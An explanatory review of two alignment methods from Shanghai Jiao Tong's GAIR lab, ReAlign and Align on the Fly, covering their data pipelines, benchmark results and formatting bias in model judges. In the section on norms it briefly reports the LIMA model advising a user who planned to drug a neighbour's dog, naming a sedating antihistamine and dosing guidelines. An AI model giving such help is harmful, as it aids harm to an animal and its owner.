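# ReAlign and Align on the Fly: two alignment methods from Shanghai Jiao Tong University's GAIR lab

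## What problems were ReAlign and Align on the Fly meant to solve?

ReAlign and Align on the Fly, both from the Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, are methods for making chatbots answer as people want. *Reformatted Alignment* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReAlign, which rewrites the answers in a training set into a better layout before a model learns from them. *Align on the Fly* (Xu, Chern and colleagues, 2023) introduced On-the-fly Preference Optimization (OPO), which leaves the model unchanged. When a question arrives, OPO looks up relevant laws and moral rules and adds them to the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers.

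Xu and colleagues posted Align on the Fly on arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 26 December 2023. It seems not to have appeared in a journal or at a conference. In March 2026 arXiv still listed only one version and no publication venue, and the paper's GAIR-NLP code page doesn't name one either. ReAlign reached arXiv in February 2024. Fan and colleagues published it that November in the Findings of EMNLP 2024, a companion volume to the main proceedings of a large conference on language processing, though the header on its first page misprints the conference as EACL. Pengfei Liu, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong, and Ethan Chern, his doctoral student, co-wrote both papers. Unrelated methods have similar names, including Re-Align, which Chengxuan Qian and others published in 2025 for models that handle both images and text, and OPAD, from *On-the-Fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided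 Decoding*.

In both papers, an aligned answer is one that fits people's preferences and norms. For ReAlign, that means an answer that is helpful, accurate and easy to read. For OPO, it means one that agrees with the law and with accepted morals. Elsewhere in AI safety, "alignment" often refers to keeping a capable system from deceiving people or escaping their control, but neither paper's experiments address those problems.

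### How a model learns to answer

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous amount of raw text. Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge, but it does not make the model a chatbot. Given the question "How to cook an omelette?", a model that has only been pretrained may well continue with more questions about eggs, since lists of questions are common on the web.

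Instruction data supplies the missing habit. It consists of pairs, each with a user's query and an answer worth imitating. The omelette question could be one such query, with the body of a how-to article as its answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on these pairs until it tends to produce answers like them. For a query q and an answer made of the tokens r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, the training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to lower this sum:

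−[ log p(r₁ | q) + log p(r₂ | q, r₁) + … + log p(rₙ | q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁) ]

Each p is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the answer, given the query and the tokens before it. Every token counts equally, so training makes a wrong cooking time in the recipe more likely, just as it does a chatty greeting at the start. The model therefore learns both the content and the style of the answers, including their faults.

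Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot using people's judgements of its answers. For example, the chatbot writes two omelette recipes and a person marks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will like, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. They usually apply RLHF after supervised fine-tuning. ReAlign changes only the instruction data, so a developer could still use RLHF afterwards. OPO requires no further training, but it needs a model that already follows instructions.

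### The cost of good answers

In early 2023 developers commonly fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of pairs, and sometimes on millions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used only 1,000 in *LIMA*, short for "Less Is More for Alignment". (Liu is again Pengfei Liu, then at Carnegie Mellon.) They took 750 question-and-answer pairs from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote most of the other 250 themselves, and fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model on the full set.

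Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written pairs.

Zhou and colleagues explained this with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, provided the answers are good and the queries varied. The teaching text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents the idea, comparing the model to a student who learns more from a few well-chosen examples than from hundreds of poor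 ones.

Some smaller experiments in the LIMA paper matter more for ReAlign than the headline comparison does. Using a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, Zhou and colleagues enlarged the training set up to sixteenfold and saw no gain in quality, as graded by ChatGPT. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. The filter kept answers that readers had voted for and removed those that were very short, very long or in the first person, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better content and how much from a more suitable form. The researchers also gave their own hand-written answers a uniform pattern, often a brief acknowledgement of the question followed by the answer, and preliminary tests suggested that this consistency improved the model. If layout alone can do that, it makes sense to reformat existing answers.

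One alternative is to write good answers from scratch, but Zhou and colleagues conceded that their 1,000 examples took considerable mental effort and that this effort was hard to scale up. Fan and colleagues add that many subjects require expert writers. Having a stronger model write the answers takes less work, and Alpaca's answers came from OpenAI's DaVinci003. Other researchers select the best pairs from a large existing dataset, but Fan and colleagues point out that these datasets are mostly machine-written too, so the selected pairs inherit their factual errors and the source model's style.

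The best-known warning about such copying comes from Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly gathered from conversations that users had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of knowledge, factual recall and programming, the fine-tuned models did no better than the original models, and sometimes did worse. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both answer a technical question about two machine-learning algorithms with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, while the imitation model's is wrong throughout but sounds just as confident.

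Fan and colleagues cite this work for the claim that machine-written data contains errors, which is a slightly loose reading. In the algorithm example, the error came from the weaker model, which had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style without acquiring its knowledge, and not from ChatGPT's answer. Both problems are real, but checking the training answers for mistakes would help with copied errors and do little for a model that lacks the knowledge behind the answers.

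The same study weakens part of the case for LIMA, because LIMA's headline figures also rest on the preferences of crowd workers, who can miss factual errors in a confident, well-organised answer. Zhou and colleagues did grade 50 answers themselves and judged that 88% met the requirements of the prompt, which is reassuring, though the sample is small. Gudibande and colleagues agree with them on the larger point, that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, and so advise developers to build better base models before collecting more imitation data.

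ReAlign was meant to produce training data as good as hand-written data at close to the cost of machine-written data. People specify the layout they prefer for answers to each kind of task, and a language model, GPT-3.5, rearranges existing answers to match. Fan and colleagues say this is done "without directly using distilled LLM knowledge". They hope the substance still comes from the original answer, which in some datasets a person wrote. That is reasonable, but every answer is still rewritten by a stronger proprietary model, which may add habits or knowledge of its own. And if raters reward good layout for its own sake, ReAlign will score well with them even if its answers are no more accurate. Tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, are therefore better evidence for ReAlign than preference scores.

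### Norms that vary and change

A format can stay the same for years and suit users almost anywhere, but norms are harder to convey with a handful of examples, as LIMA's results suggest. Its training set included 13 prompts with a harmful or toxic element, paired with answers that refused part or all of the request and explained why. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. In one of these, a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, and the model suggested a sedating antihistamine and gave guidelines for using it.

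Xu and colleagues address a different problem, which better training examples would not solve. Norms differ between groups of people and change over time. The legal drinking age is 21 in the United States and 18 in Britain, so a chatbot that has learned only one of these figures as the rule will mislead users in the other country. When a legislature changes the age, a model's correct answer can become wrong from one day to the next. Social customs also vary and change, usually without an official date for the change.

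Align on the Fly calls the usual approach internalized alignment. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF both store values in the model's parameters. No single parameter holds a rule such as the drinking age, so a developer can't simply overwrite it. To change what the model has learned, the developer has to collect new examples, train again, and check that the old rule has gone and that nothing else has broken. The results of Gudibande and colleagues suggest that the examples would need to be quite specific. Broad imitation data did not improve their models' factual recall, while 6,000 synthetic pairs modelled on one set of factual questions improved it sharply on that set. By analogy, a developer who wanted a model to learn the laws of several countries would probably need training data on each of them, and more whenever the laws changed.

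Externalized alignment keeps the rules outside the model as ordinary text. OPO stores them in a searchable rule memory, and the model receives the relevant ones along with the question. Changing a rule then means editing a document. Two countries can use the same model with different rules, and anyone who doubts an answer can look up the rules it was based on.

The approach can only use norms that somebody has written down, so it suits laws better than manners. It also relies on a good deal of prior training, because a rule in the prompt won't have much effect unless the model has learned to follow instructions. Even then, the search may retrieve the wrong rule, or the model may not follow the right one.

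The search uses an embedding model, which converts text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. OPO's software converts every rule once, using a model from OpenAI, and saves the results. It then converts each new question and retrieves the rules whose lists are closest to the question's. A question about keeping a wallet found in the street can therefore match a statute on "lost property" even if the two share no important word.

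A toy case with two numbers per text shows the arithmetic (real embeddings have hundreds or thousands). Suppose the wallet question becomes (0.9, 0.1), the rule on lost property (0.8, 0.2) and a rule on parking (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of closeness, cosine similarity, multiplies the lists position by position, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| |b|)

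The lost-property rule scores about 0.99 and the parking rule about 0.22, so the first goes into the prompt. The score measures only how similar two texts are in meaning. A lost-property law that is from another country or has been repealed could score just as high, so a retrieval-based system also needs a record of where each rule applies and whether it is still in force.

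## How does ReAlign rewrite training data, and how much did models improve?

ReAlign takes an existing instruction dataset, keeps the queries and rewrites some of the answers. Fan and colleagues illustrate it with a problem from Open-Platypus, a collection of about 25,000 questions in science, mathematics and logic, most of them written by people. The problem is to count the three-digit numbers below 500 in which at least two digits are the same. The original answer is correct but hard to follow, because it is unbroken prose with a stray remark partway through about whether the second digit can be zero. It takes the 4 × 10 × 10 = 400 three-digit numbers below 500 and subtracts the 4 × 9 × 8 = 288 that have no repeated digit, which leaves 112.

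### From query to rewritten answer

A classifier begins by assigning the query to one of 46 tasks, such as writing an email, correcting code or verifying a fact. In the paper's notation this is

t = C(q)

where q is the query, C the classifier and t the task, in this case "math puzzles". The classifier is a language model too. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 1,395 labelled queries until it could output the name of the right task. On 143 other queries its accuracy was 78.32%, or 112 correct. The test set had only two to eight queries per task, too few to show which tasks the classifier tends to confuse. Its mistakes matter because the later steps depend on the task. If it takes a request for a story to be a how-to question, ReAlign may try to turn the story into a set of instructions.

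Each task has its own format, f. The one for maths puzzles consists of a short analysis, a list of solution steps, a list explaining those steps, the result and a conclusion. The format for fact verification is a verdict followed by an explanation, while the one for emails has nine points, from the subject line to proofreading. To design the formats, Fan and colleagues collected sample answers from GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's Bard, summarised and improved their layouts, and drew up several candidates for each task. Four people from outside the author team then chose the ones they liked best, so the "human preferences" in ReAlign are largely theirs. In the first version of the paper, Fan and colleagues mention no such vote, only an investigation of users' preferences.

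ReAlign always keeps the original answer for 11 of the 46 tasks, including stories, poems, translation, paraphrasing, summaries, role-play and personal advice. The reason is clearest for stories and poems, which have no suitable standard layout. A model trained on stories with identical sections would probably write worse ones.

Five tasks depend heavily on facts: open questions, fact verification, recommendations, how-to questions and explanations. For these, ReAlign searches Google for the query and keeps the top five snippets as evidence:

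E = R(q)

ReAlign skips this step for the digit puzzle. In the paper's fact-verification example, the query is whether a robotic vacuum can clean both carpets and hard floors, and the original answer is the single word "True". The new answer keeps that verdict and adds an explanation from the search results, including a useful warning that these machines may lack the power to deep-clean carpets. It also adds an unrequested recommendation, naming one Roomba model as a top choice for hardwood floors. For tasks like this one, ReAlign does more than reformat the answer, because most of the new answer's content comes from the web.

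GPT-3.5 then writes the new answer, r̂, from the query, the original answer r, the format and any evidence:

r̂ = LLM(q, r, f, E)

For tasks without a search, E is omitted. In what Fan and colleagues call adaptive rewriting, GPT-3.5 is instructed to check first whether the format meets the requirements of the query, and to copy the old answer if it doesn't. For example, two lists and a conclusion would be wrong for a user who wants a one-sentence reply. If the format does fit, GPT-3.5 has to change the layout, preserve the meaning and information, and make sure the result answers the question correctly. It produces two versions each time, and ReAlign keeps the longer one. The paper gives no reason for this, but GPT-3.5 sometimes returned only the sentences it had changed, and choosing the longer version would help avoid that.

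The rewritten solution to the digit puzzle has five labelled parts. The calculation is a numbered list of three steps, followed by bullet points explaining the factors 4, 9 and 8, and the stray remark is gone. The new version is easier to check than the original but somewhat padded, since the "Result" and the "Conclusion" both give the total of 112 in nearly the same words.

Finally, filters restore the original answer where the rewriting seems to have failed. ReAlign discards a new answer if it is less than half as long as the old one or, in programming tasks, if only one version contains code. It rejects a rewritten answer to an exam question if the correct result is missing. It also rejects a rewritten plan if the query contains no word such as "plan", because the classifier has then probably chosen the wrong task. The exam category excludes mathematics, and Fan and colleagues describe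 no equivalent check for maths puzzles, so none of these filters would have caught GPT-3.5 changing 112 to 121.

### How many answers changed, and how many got worse

Besides Open-Platypus, Fan and colleagues rewrote two other general datasets: No Robots, with 10,000 pairs by skilled human writers, and the machine-written Alpaca. They counted an answer as rewritten if its edit rate was above 0.2. The edit rate is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the old answer into the new one, divided by the length of the longer answer. By this measure, ReAlign rewrote 28.5% of the answers in Open-Platypus, 15.9% in No Robots and 29.9% in Alpaca. Average answer length changed little, falling from 225 to 207 tokens in Open-Platypus, staying at about 212 in No Robots and rising from 66 to 72 in Alpaca. Longer training answers are therefore unlikely to explain much of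 the improvement in the general tests.

Rewriting the data, including the searches, cost about $5.80 for Open-Platypus, $3.50 for No Robots and $8.70 for Alpaca, and took between three and eight hours per dataset. These totals exclude designing the 46 formats and labelling queries for the classifier, but developers only have to do that work once if they reuse the formats and the classifier.

Fan and colleagues also manually compared 100 rewritten Open-Platypus answers with the originals. They judged 40 of the rewrites better, 40 equally good and 20 worse. Seven of the worse rewrites came from the classifier choosing the wrong task, six from GPT-3.5 not following instructions, five from GPT-3.5 altering a correct answer and two from incomplete output, while none came from faulty search results.

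ReAlign changed roughly 7,100 answers in this dataset, so a rate of five in 100 would mean about 350 newly corrupted answers, or 1.4% of all the pairs. Because the sample had only 100 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11% of the rewritten answers. Some of the originals will have been wrong already, and the audit doesn't show how often ReAlign fixed them. Still, a method meant to avoid the errors of machine-written data introduced new errors into data written mostly by people.

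Fan and colleagues blame the limited ability of GPT-3.5 and suggest using GPT-4 or a model trained specially for reformatting. Evidence from a related method supports them. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), researchers had language models rewrite web text into training answers, then fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on a few thousand of them. The model did worse when the rewriter was the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 than when it was the 70-billion-parameter one, and a less thoroughly aligned rewriter also gave poorer results. The researchers concluded that a good rewriter may need considerable knowledge of its own. If that is also true of ReAlign, part of its benefit comes from GPT-3.5's knowledge.

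### Small gains in general quality

To test whether the new answers made better training data, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B and the smaller Mistral-7B on each dataset with and without ReAlign. They measured general quality as the average of four scores, all based on the judgments of other language models. For the first score, GPT-3.5 compared each model's answers with a reference system's on the AlpacaEval benchmark, and the percentage of wins was divided by ten. For the second, Auto-J, an open judge model that three of the researchers had helped to build, rated the answers to the same prompts. GPT-4 supplied the other two by grading answers on MT-Bench, which has two-turn conversations, and on the 80 questions of Vicuna-Bench.

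| Training data | LLaMA-2-13B, original | LLaMA-2-13B, ReAlign | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, ReAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Platypus | 6.18 | 6.24 | 6.66 | 6.74 |
| No Robots | 5.44 | 5.65 | 5.45 | 5.68 |
| Alpaca | 5.17 | 5.44 | 5.67 | 5.79 |

All six comparisons favour ReAlign, which would be fairly unlikely if it had no effect. But the gains are small, between 0.06 and 0.27 points on a scale of about ten, and the paper gives no margins of error. The results behind the smallest gain were also mixed. When LLaMA-2-13B trained on the rewritten Open-Platypus, its win rate rose from 55.71% to 58.20% and its Vicuna-Bench score from 8.28 to 8.45. But its Auto-J rating fell from 4.93 to 4.81 and its MT-Bench average from 5.94 to 5.88.

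The drop on MT-Bench came entirely from the second turn of the conversations, where the score fell from 5.16 to 4.86. Second-turn scores rose in three of the six comparisons and fell in the other three. ReAlign rewrites only single answers, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this could harm a model's follow-up replies.

Factual accuracy also improved slightly. Fan and colleagues asked the LLaMA-2-13B models 100 questions from Natural Questions, a public set of factual questions with verified answers, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10 against the correct answers. Rewriting the Open-Platypus training data with ReAlign raised the average score from 5.1 to 5.5. When they rewrote the dataset without the Google results, the average was 5.3. Retrieval therefore seems to account for about half of the improvement, although differences of 0.2 on 100 questions are weak evidence.

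The same ablation gives less support to the idea that layout alone improves general quality. Without retrieval, the composite score on Open-Platypus was 6.18, the same as with the original data. The evidence from Google may have produced the whole gain, or the gain of 0.06 may have been just noise. Fan and colleagues ran this ablation only on Open-Platypus, where ReAlign had helped least, so it can't show what produced the larger gains on the other two datasets.

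Fan and colleagues also tried forced rewriting, in which GPT-3.5 applies the format to every answer in the eligible tasks, whether or not it suits the query. The factuality score rose to 5.6, probably because more answers included search results, but the composite score fell to 6.17. They suggest that the model had learned to focus less on what users asked for. That seems plausible, and it is a reason to keep the adaptive check.

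Training a model to be more helpful can make it worse at other things, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. Fan and colleagues checked for it on BIG-Bench Hard and AGIEval, two benchmarks they treat as tests of knowledge, though both also require a good deal of reasoning. They found no sign of it. LLaMA-2-13B's average score rose from 39.65 to 41.35 with Open-Platypus and from 35.3 to 37.9 with Alpaca. These benchmarks have fixed answers, so a judge's taste in formatting can't have inflated the results.

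### The "67% boost"

The paper's abstract states that "a mere 5%" of the ReAlign data gives a 67% boost in general alignment ability, and Fan and colleagues repeat the figure on their project page. A reader could easily take this to mean that the model became 67% better. The figure comes from an experiment in which they trained LLaMA-2-13B on Alpaca with different numbers of rewritten answers and left the others as they were. The composite was 5.17 with none, 5.35 at the 5% level and 5.44 with all of them, so the calculation is

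(5.35 − 5.17) / (5.44 − 5.17) = 0.18 / 0.27 ≈ 67%

The model's score rose by 3.5%, about two thirds of the 5.2% gain from the complete set of rewritten answers.

The "5%" means 5% of the whole Alpaca dataset, or about 2,600 answers, which is roughly a sixth of the answers ReAlign rewrote. Fan and colleagues put the complete set of rewritten answers at 29.9% on the same scale, which is the share of Alpaca that ReAlign changed.

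Fan and colleagues conclude that a model needs only a few examples to learn a style, as the LIMA experiments had suggested. The first few thousand rewritten answers may have produced most of the improvement, but the other scores make it hard to be sure. The composite was 5.32 at 10% and 5.34 at 20%, slightly lower than at 5%, before it rose to 5.44 with the full set. Since doubling the number of rewritten answers from 5% to 10% lowered the score by 0.03, chance probably affects each of these figures by at least that much, and a ratio of two such small differences isn't reliable. Average scores on the knowledge benchmarks rose more steadily as the share of rewritten answers grew, from 35.3 to 36.8, 37.1, 37.6 and 37.9.

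### Do model judges just like tidy answers?

Language models supplied every part of the composite score, and there is good evidence that many of them favour formatted answers even when the content is the same. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) had models choose between answers with a certain kind of formatting and the same answers with it removed. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with a list 75.75% of the time and the version with bold text 89.5% of the time. In larger collections of past judgements, people leaned the same way, but usually less strongly than GPT-4. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five newer models on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models chose markdown between 73% and 97% of the time,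 and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators.

Preferring structured answers isn't always a mistake, though. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time, but they also collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs, and people mostly agreed with the models. They tested five features that might mislead reward models, which stand in for human raters in RLHF. Structure caused the least disagreement with people, at about 15%, while jargon and vagueness each caused more than 50%. This human sample is much larger than Soumik's, and it suggests that users also want part of what model judges reward in ReAlign.

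Fan and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments of readability with their own. GPT-4 and the researchers each chose the more readable of two answers to the Vicuna-Bench questions, one from LLaMA-2-13B trained on the original data and one from the same model trained on the data after ReAlign had rewritten it. The researchers did not know which model had written which answer.

| Training data | GPT-4: ReAlign better / tie / worse | Authors: ReAlign better / tie / worse |
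|---|---|---|
| Open-Platypus | 40.0% / 38.8% / 21.3% | 30.0% / 47.5% / 22.5% |
| No Robots | 35.0% / 31.3% / 33.8% | 35.0% / 43.8% / 21.3% |
| Alpaca | 28.8% / 45.0% / 26.3% | 20.0% / 71.3% / 8.8% |

The authors saw far more ties than GPT-4 did, which they attributed to GPT-4 being swayed by surface formatting while people read more carefully. That explanation fits the Open-Platypus results, where GPT-4 favoured ReAlign by 19 percentage points and the authors by only 8. It doesn't fit No Robots or Alpaca, where GPT-4 was almost evenly split but the authors favoured ReAlign by 14 and 11 points respectively. If GPT-4 had simply rewarded ReAlign's layout, it would have favoured ReAlign more than the authors did on those datasets too. The authors may also have been biased, since they had designed the formats and could well have recognised them. Raters from outside the team would have been more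 convincing.

How much a preference for formatting distorts a score probably depends on the question. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, paired correct plain-text answers to mathematics problems with wrong answers in professional formatting. Three recent models chose the correct answer between 91% and 98% of the time. Their accuracy fell to between 51% and 79% when the wrong answer to a factual question came with invented citations and the correct one had none. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 may have been less robust. Many of the prompts in ReAlign's general tests also have no single right answer, which leaves more room for style to affect the score.

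Averaging several judges, as the composite does, is no sure remedy. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, describe the scores of a panel of judges with a simple model:

x = uq + vc

Here x is the list of the judges' scores for one answer, q is the answer's quality, and c is an irrelevant feature such as its layout. The lists u and v give each judge's sensitivity to q and c, respectively. Shin and Sala proved that, under certain assumptions, no amount of data on x alone is enough to tell which pattern of agreement reflects quality and which reflects layout. ReAlign's judges are more closely tied to the method than most. GPT-3.5 wrote the new training answers and then judged AlpacaEval. GPT-4, which produced half of the composite, was one of the three chatbots whose layouts Fan and colleagues adapted for their formats.

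Shin and Sala propose changing an answer's layout while keeping its content the same, then having the same judges score both versions. Since the content is identical, any difference in the scores reflects formatting and random noise. ReAlign could be checked in a similar way by stripping the lists and headings from both models' answers and seeing how much of the gain is left. Fan and colleagues report no such test, but they did train models on rewritten mathematics problems, where a program can mark each answer by comparing its final number with the correct one.

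## Why did reformatting answers raise mathematics scores?

ReAlign's largest gains came in mathematics. Fan and colleagues rewrote the training answers in GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a dataset of competition problems. Each has about 7,500 training problems. They used forced rewriting, so GPT-3.5 applied the format to every answer. Then they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B on one dataset at a time, with either the original or the rewritten answers, and tested each model on new problems from both datasets.

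| Model and training data | GSM8K test, original | GSM8K test, ReAlign | MATH test, original | MATH test, ReAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, GSM8K | 46.77% | 56.63% | 5.02% | 5.46% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, MATH | 14.48% | 25.17% | 6.14% | 7.14% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 61.25% | 68.16% | 10.64% | 12.70% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.35% | 38.21% | 13.18% | 15.30% |

All eight comparisons favour ReAlign, and the gains on GSM8K are too large to be explained by a lucky set of test problems. LLaMA's score there rose by 9.86 points, or about 130 more correct answers out of roughly 1,300. The gains on MATH are much smaller. After training on rewritten MATH answers, LLaMA solved 50 more of the 5,000 test problems and still failed about 93% of them. Rewriting seems to have helped mainly with problems the models could already almost solve.

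These figures come from the EMNLP version of the paper. In the arXiv version's main table, Mistral's GSM8K scores after GSM8K training are lower, at 57.62% with the original answers and 62.47% with ReAlign, although an appendix to that version has the higher scores. Fan and colleagues don't explain the difference. ReAlign's gain is 4.9 points with the lower scores and 6.9 with the higher ones, so small differences between Mistral's scores deserve little weight.

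The marking program treated the last number in each response as the answer. ReAlign's rewritten solution to the digit puzzle ends by stating that 112 integers "less than 500" have a repeated digit, so the program would take 500 as the answer. The original GSM8K answers end with the result on its own line, which makes them easier to mark this way. Any bias in the marking therefore probably didn't favour ReAlign.

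### Format, explanation or length?

Fan and colleagues considered whether the gains came from the rewritten answers' clearer format, fuller explanations, or greater length. To separate these possibilities, they had GPT-3.5 write a step-by-step explanation of each answer without ReAlign's format, and trained models on the explanations. They also tried two variants of the format on GSM8K, one that kept the calculations apart from the text and one that put double angle brackets around each equation.

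| GSM8K training answers | Average length in tokens | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 131 | 46.77% | 61.25% |
| Explanation only | 342 | 48.60% | 53.37% |
| ReAlign | 328 | 56.63% | 68.16% |
| ReAlign, separate calculations | not given | 55.57% | 62.09% |
| ReAlign, marked equations | not given | 57.01% | 63.61% |

Length alone can't explain these results. The explanations were slightly longer than ReAlign's answers, yet they raised LLaMA's score by less than two points and lowered Mistral's by nearly eight. On MATH, the explanations were shorter than ReAlign's answers (294 tokens against 375). LLaMA scored slightly higher with the explanations (7.30% against 7.14%), but Mistral scored lower (13.94% against 15.30%). Length may still contribute, since nobody tested a short version of ReAlign's format.

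The case for format is weaker, because the explanations also differed from ReAlign's answers in other ways. The sample explanation that GPT-3.5 received for GSM8K has structure too, since it is a numbered list, but it is padded with an opening restatement of the problem and a comment that dividing 48 by 2 "involves simple division". The sample for MATH ends with "4 rows of 8 people each". The correct answer is 4, but the marking program would read 8, so a model that learned to end its answers this way would lose marks for correct work. Padding and awkward endings could therefore account for some of the explanations' poor results.

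Fan and colleagues call human value "the most important principle in designing formats", arguing that the layouts people find natural also worked best. Their evidence is thin. Marked equations, which they consider unnatural, beat standard ReAlign on LLaMA by 0.38 points, or about five problems, and lost only on Mistral. Even that loss depends on which Mistral score is used for standard ReAlign, since the 62.47% in the arXiv version's main table is below the 63.61% for marked equations. They also did not ask users which of the three layouts they preferred. They acknowledge in their limitations that they explored the reasons for ReAlign's success only "superficially".

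### What GPT-3.5 added

According to the paper's abstract, the gain on GSM8K came "without introducing any additional data" and "merely by reformatting the response". The models saw no new problems, but the average GSM8K answer became 2.5 times as long. GPT-3.5 wrote the extra text, about 1.5 million tokens over the whole training set.

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The original answer is little more than two calculations, 48 / 2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72. ReAlign's format for mathematics also requires an analysis and a list of explanations. GPT-3.5 was told to change only the layout, but an answer this short contains nothing to go under those headings, so the model had to supply the reasoning itself. This is a mild form of distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one's output, and which Fan and colleagues had hoped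 to avoid. The gains were small for the general datasets, where average length hardly changed. This contrast fits the idea that the added reasoning mattered, though the tests were very different. The poor results with explanations suggest that extra reasoning from GPT-3.5 isn't enough by itself.

Fan and colleagues do not report two further controls that would have helped: having GPT-3.5 restate each answer at its original length, and having it solve the problems without seeing the human answers. Other researchers have run similar experiments with GPT-4.

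### Do models learn better from familiar text?

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, argue that a model learns more from answers written in a way it already finds familiar. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which for an answer of n tokens is

PPL = exp(L / n)

Here L is the sum that supervised fine-tuning is designed to reduce. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

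Their experiments used chat versions of the two models in the ReAlign paper and 1,000 training problems at a time. Mistral reached 59.7% accuracy after training on solutions that GPT-4 wrote from scratch for the GSM8K problems, and 43.4% after training on the human answers. For Llama 2, the figures were 42.8% and 36.4%. Before training, Mistral's perplexity was 2.35 on GPT-4's solutions and 4.54 on the human ones.

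GPT-4's solutions might simply have been more detailed, so Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase them. For each problem they sorted the two versions by perplexity, then trained one model on the more familiar, lower-perplexity versions and another on the less familiar ones. Mistral scored 60.0% on GSM8K with the familiar set and 54.7% with the unfamiliar one. They repeated this with Claude 3.5, with Llama 2 and on two other tasks, and the familiar set led to higher scores in all 12 comparisons, though sometimes by very little. This is good evidence that wording matters even when the content stays roughly the same.

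Familiarity may not explain most of the advantage over human answers. The less familiar GPT-4 set had a higher perplexity (5.58) than the human answers, yet Mistral still scored 11 points higher with it. Something else about GPT-4's solutions must have helped, perhaps clearer or more complete reasoning.

The closest parallel to ReAlign in their study is a set of human solutions that GPT-4 reorganised into steps, keeping the original words where it could. Training on these raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 43.4% to 49.9% and Llama 2's from 36.4% to 39.4%. Mistral scored about ten points higher when trained on GPT-4's own solutions, even though they were shorter and only slightly more familiar. Staying close to the original answer may therefore limit how much reformatting raises test scores.

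Other results show that rewriting can help without a stronger model. Ren and colleagues gave Mistral the human GSM8K answers and two examples of its own correct solutions, and had it rewrite the answers in its own style. Only 73.7% of the rewrites reached the right result, but Mistral scored 51.0% after training on those alone. In another experiment, Mistral wrote its own solutions and GPT-4 corrected the mistakes with as few changes as possible. Trained on the corrected solutions, Mistral scored 56.2%, close to its score with GPT-4's full solutions.

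The same study suggests a reason for ReAlign's gains across datasets. Mistral solved 41.3% of the GSM8K problems before any fine-tuning, but 26.4% after training on human answers to algebra problems from MATH. After training on GPT-4's answers to the same algebra problems, it solved 55.3%. Training on the original MATH answers may have similarly harmed the models in the ReAlign experiments. If so, some of the improvement on GSM8K came from avoiding that harm.

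### Later work on familiarity

Plain perplexity turned out to be an unreliable guide. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) found in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* that repetitive or step-by-step text often has low perplexity even when a model would rarely write that way and gains little from training on it. They instead use self-aligned perplexity, which is the perplexity of a candidate answer after the model has been given one of its own answers to a different question and told to follow that style. Text that departs from the model's usual way of reasoning scores worse on this measure, even if each word is easy to predict.

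In one GSM8K test, Mistral scored 62.7% after training on step-by-step answers and 59.2% after training on Claude's direct ones. Plain perplexity ranked Claude's answers higher, while self-aligned perplexity correctly ranked the step-by-step answers higher. Across all the tasks tested, choosing training answers by self-aligned perplexity gave an average accuracy of 64.19%, a modest improvement on the 62.97% for the average method. For Qwen2.5, a newer model, the choice of answer style changed GSM8K scores by less than two points. Gains as large as ReAlign's may therefore be less likely with newer models, which have less left to learn from such problems.

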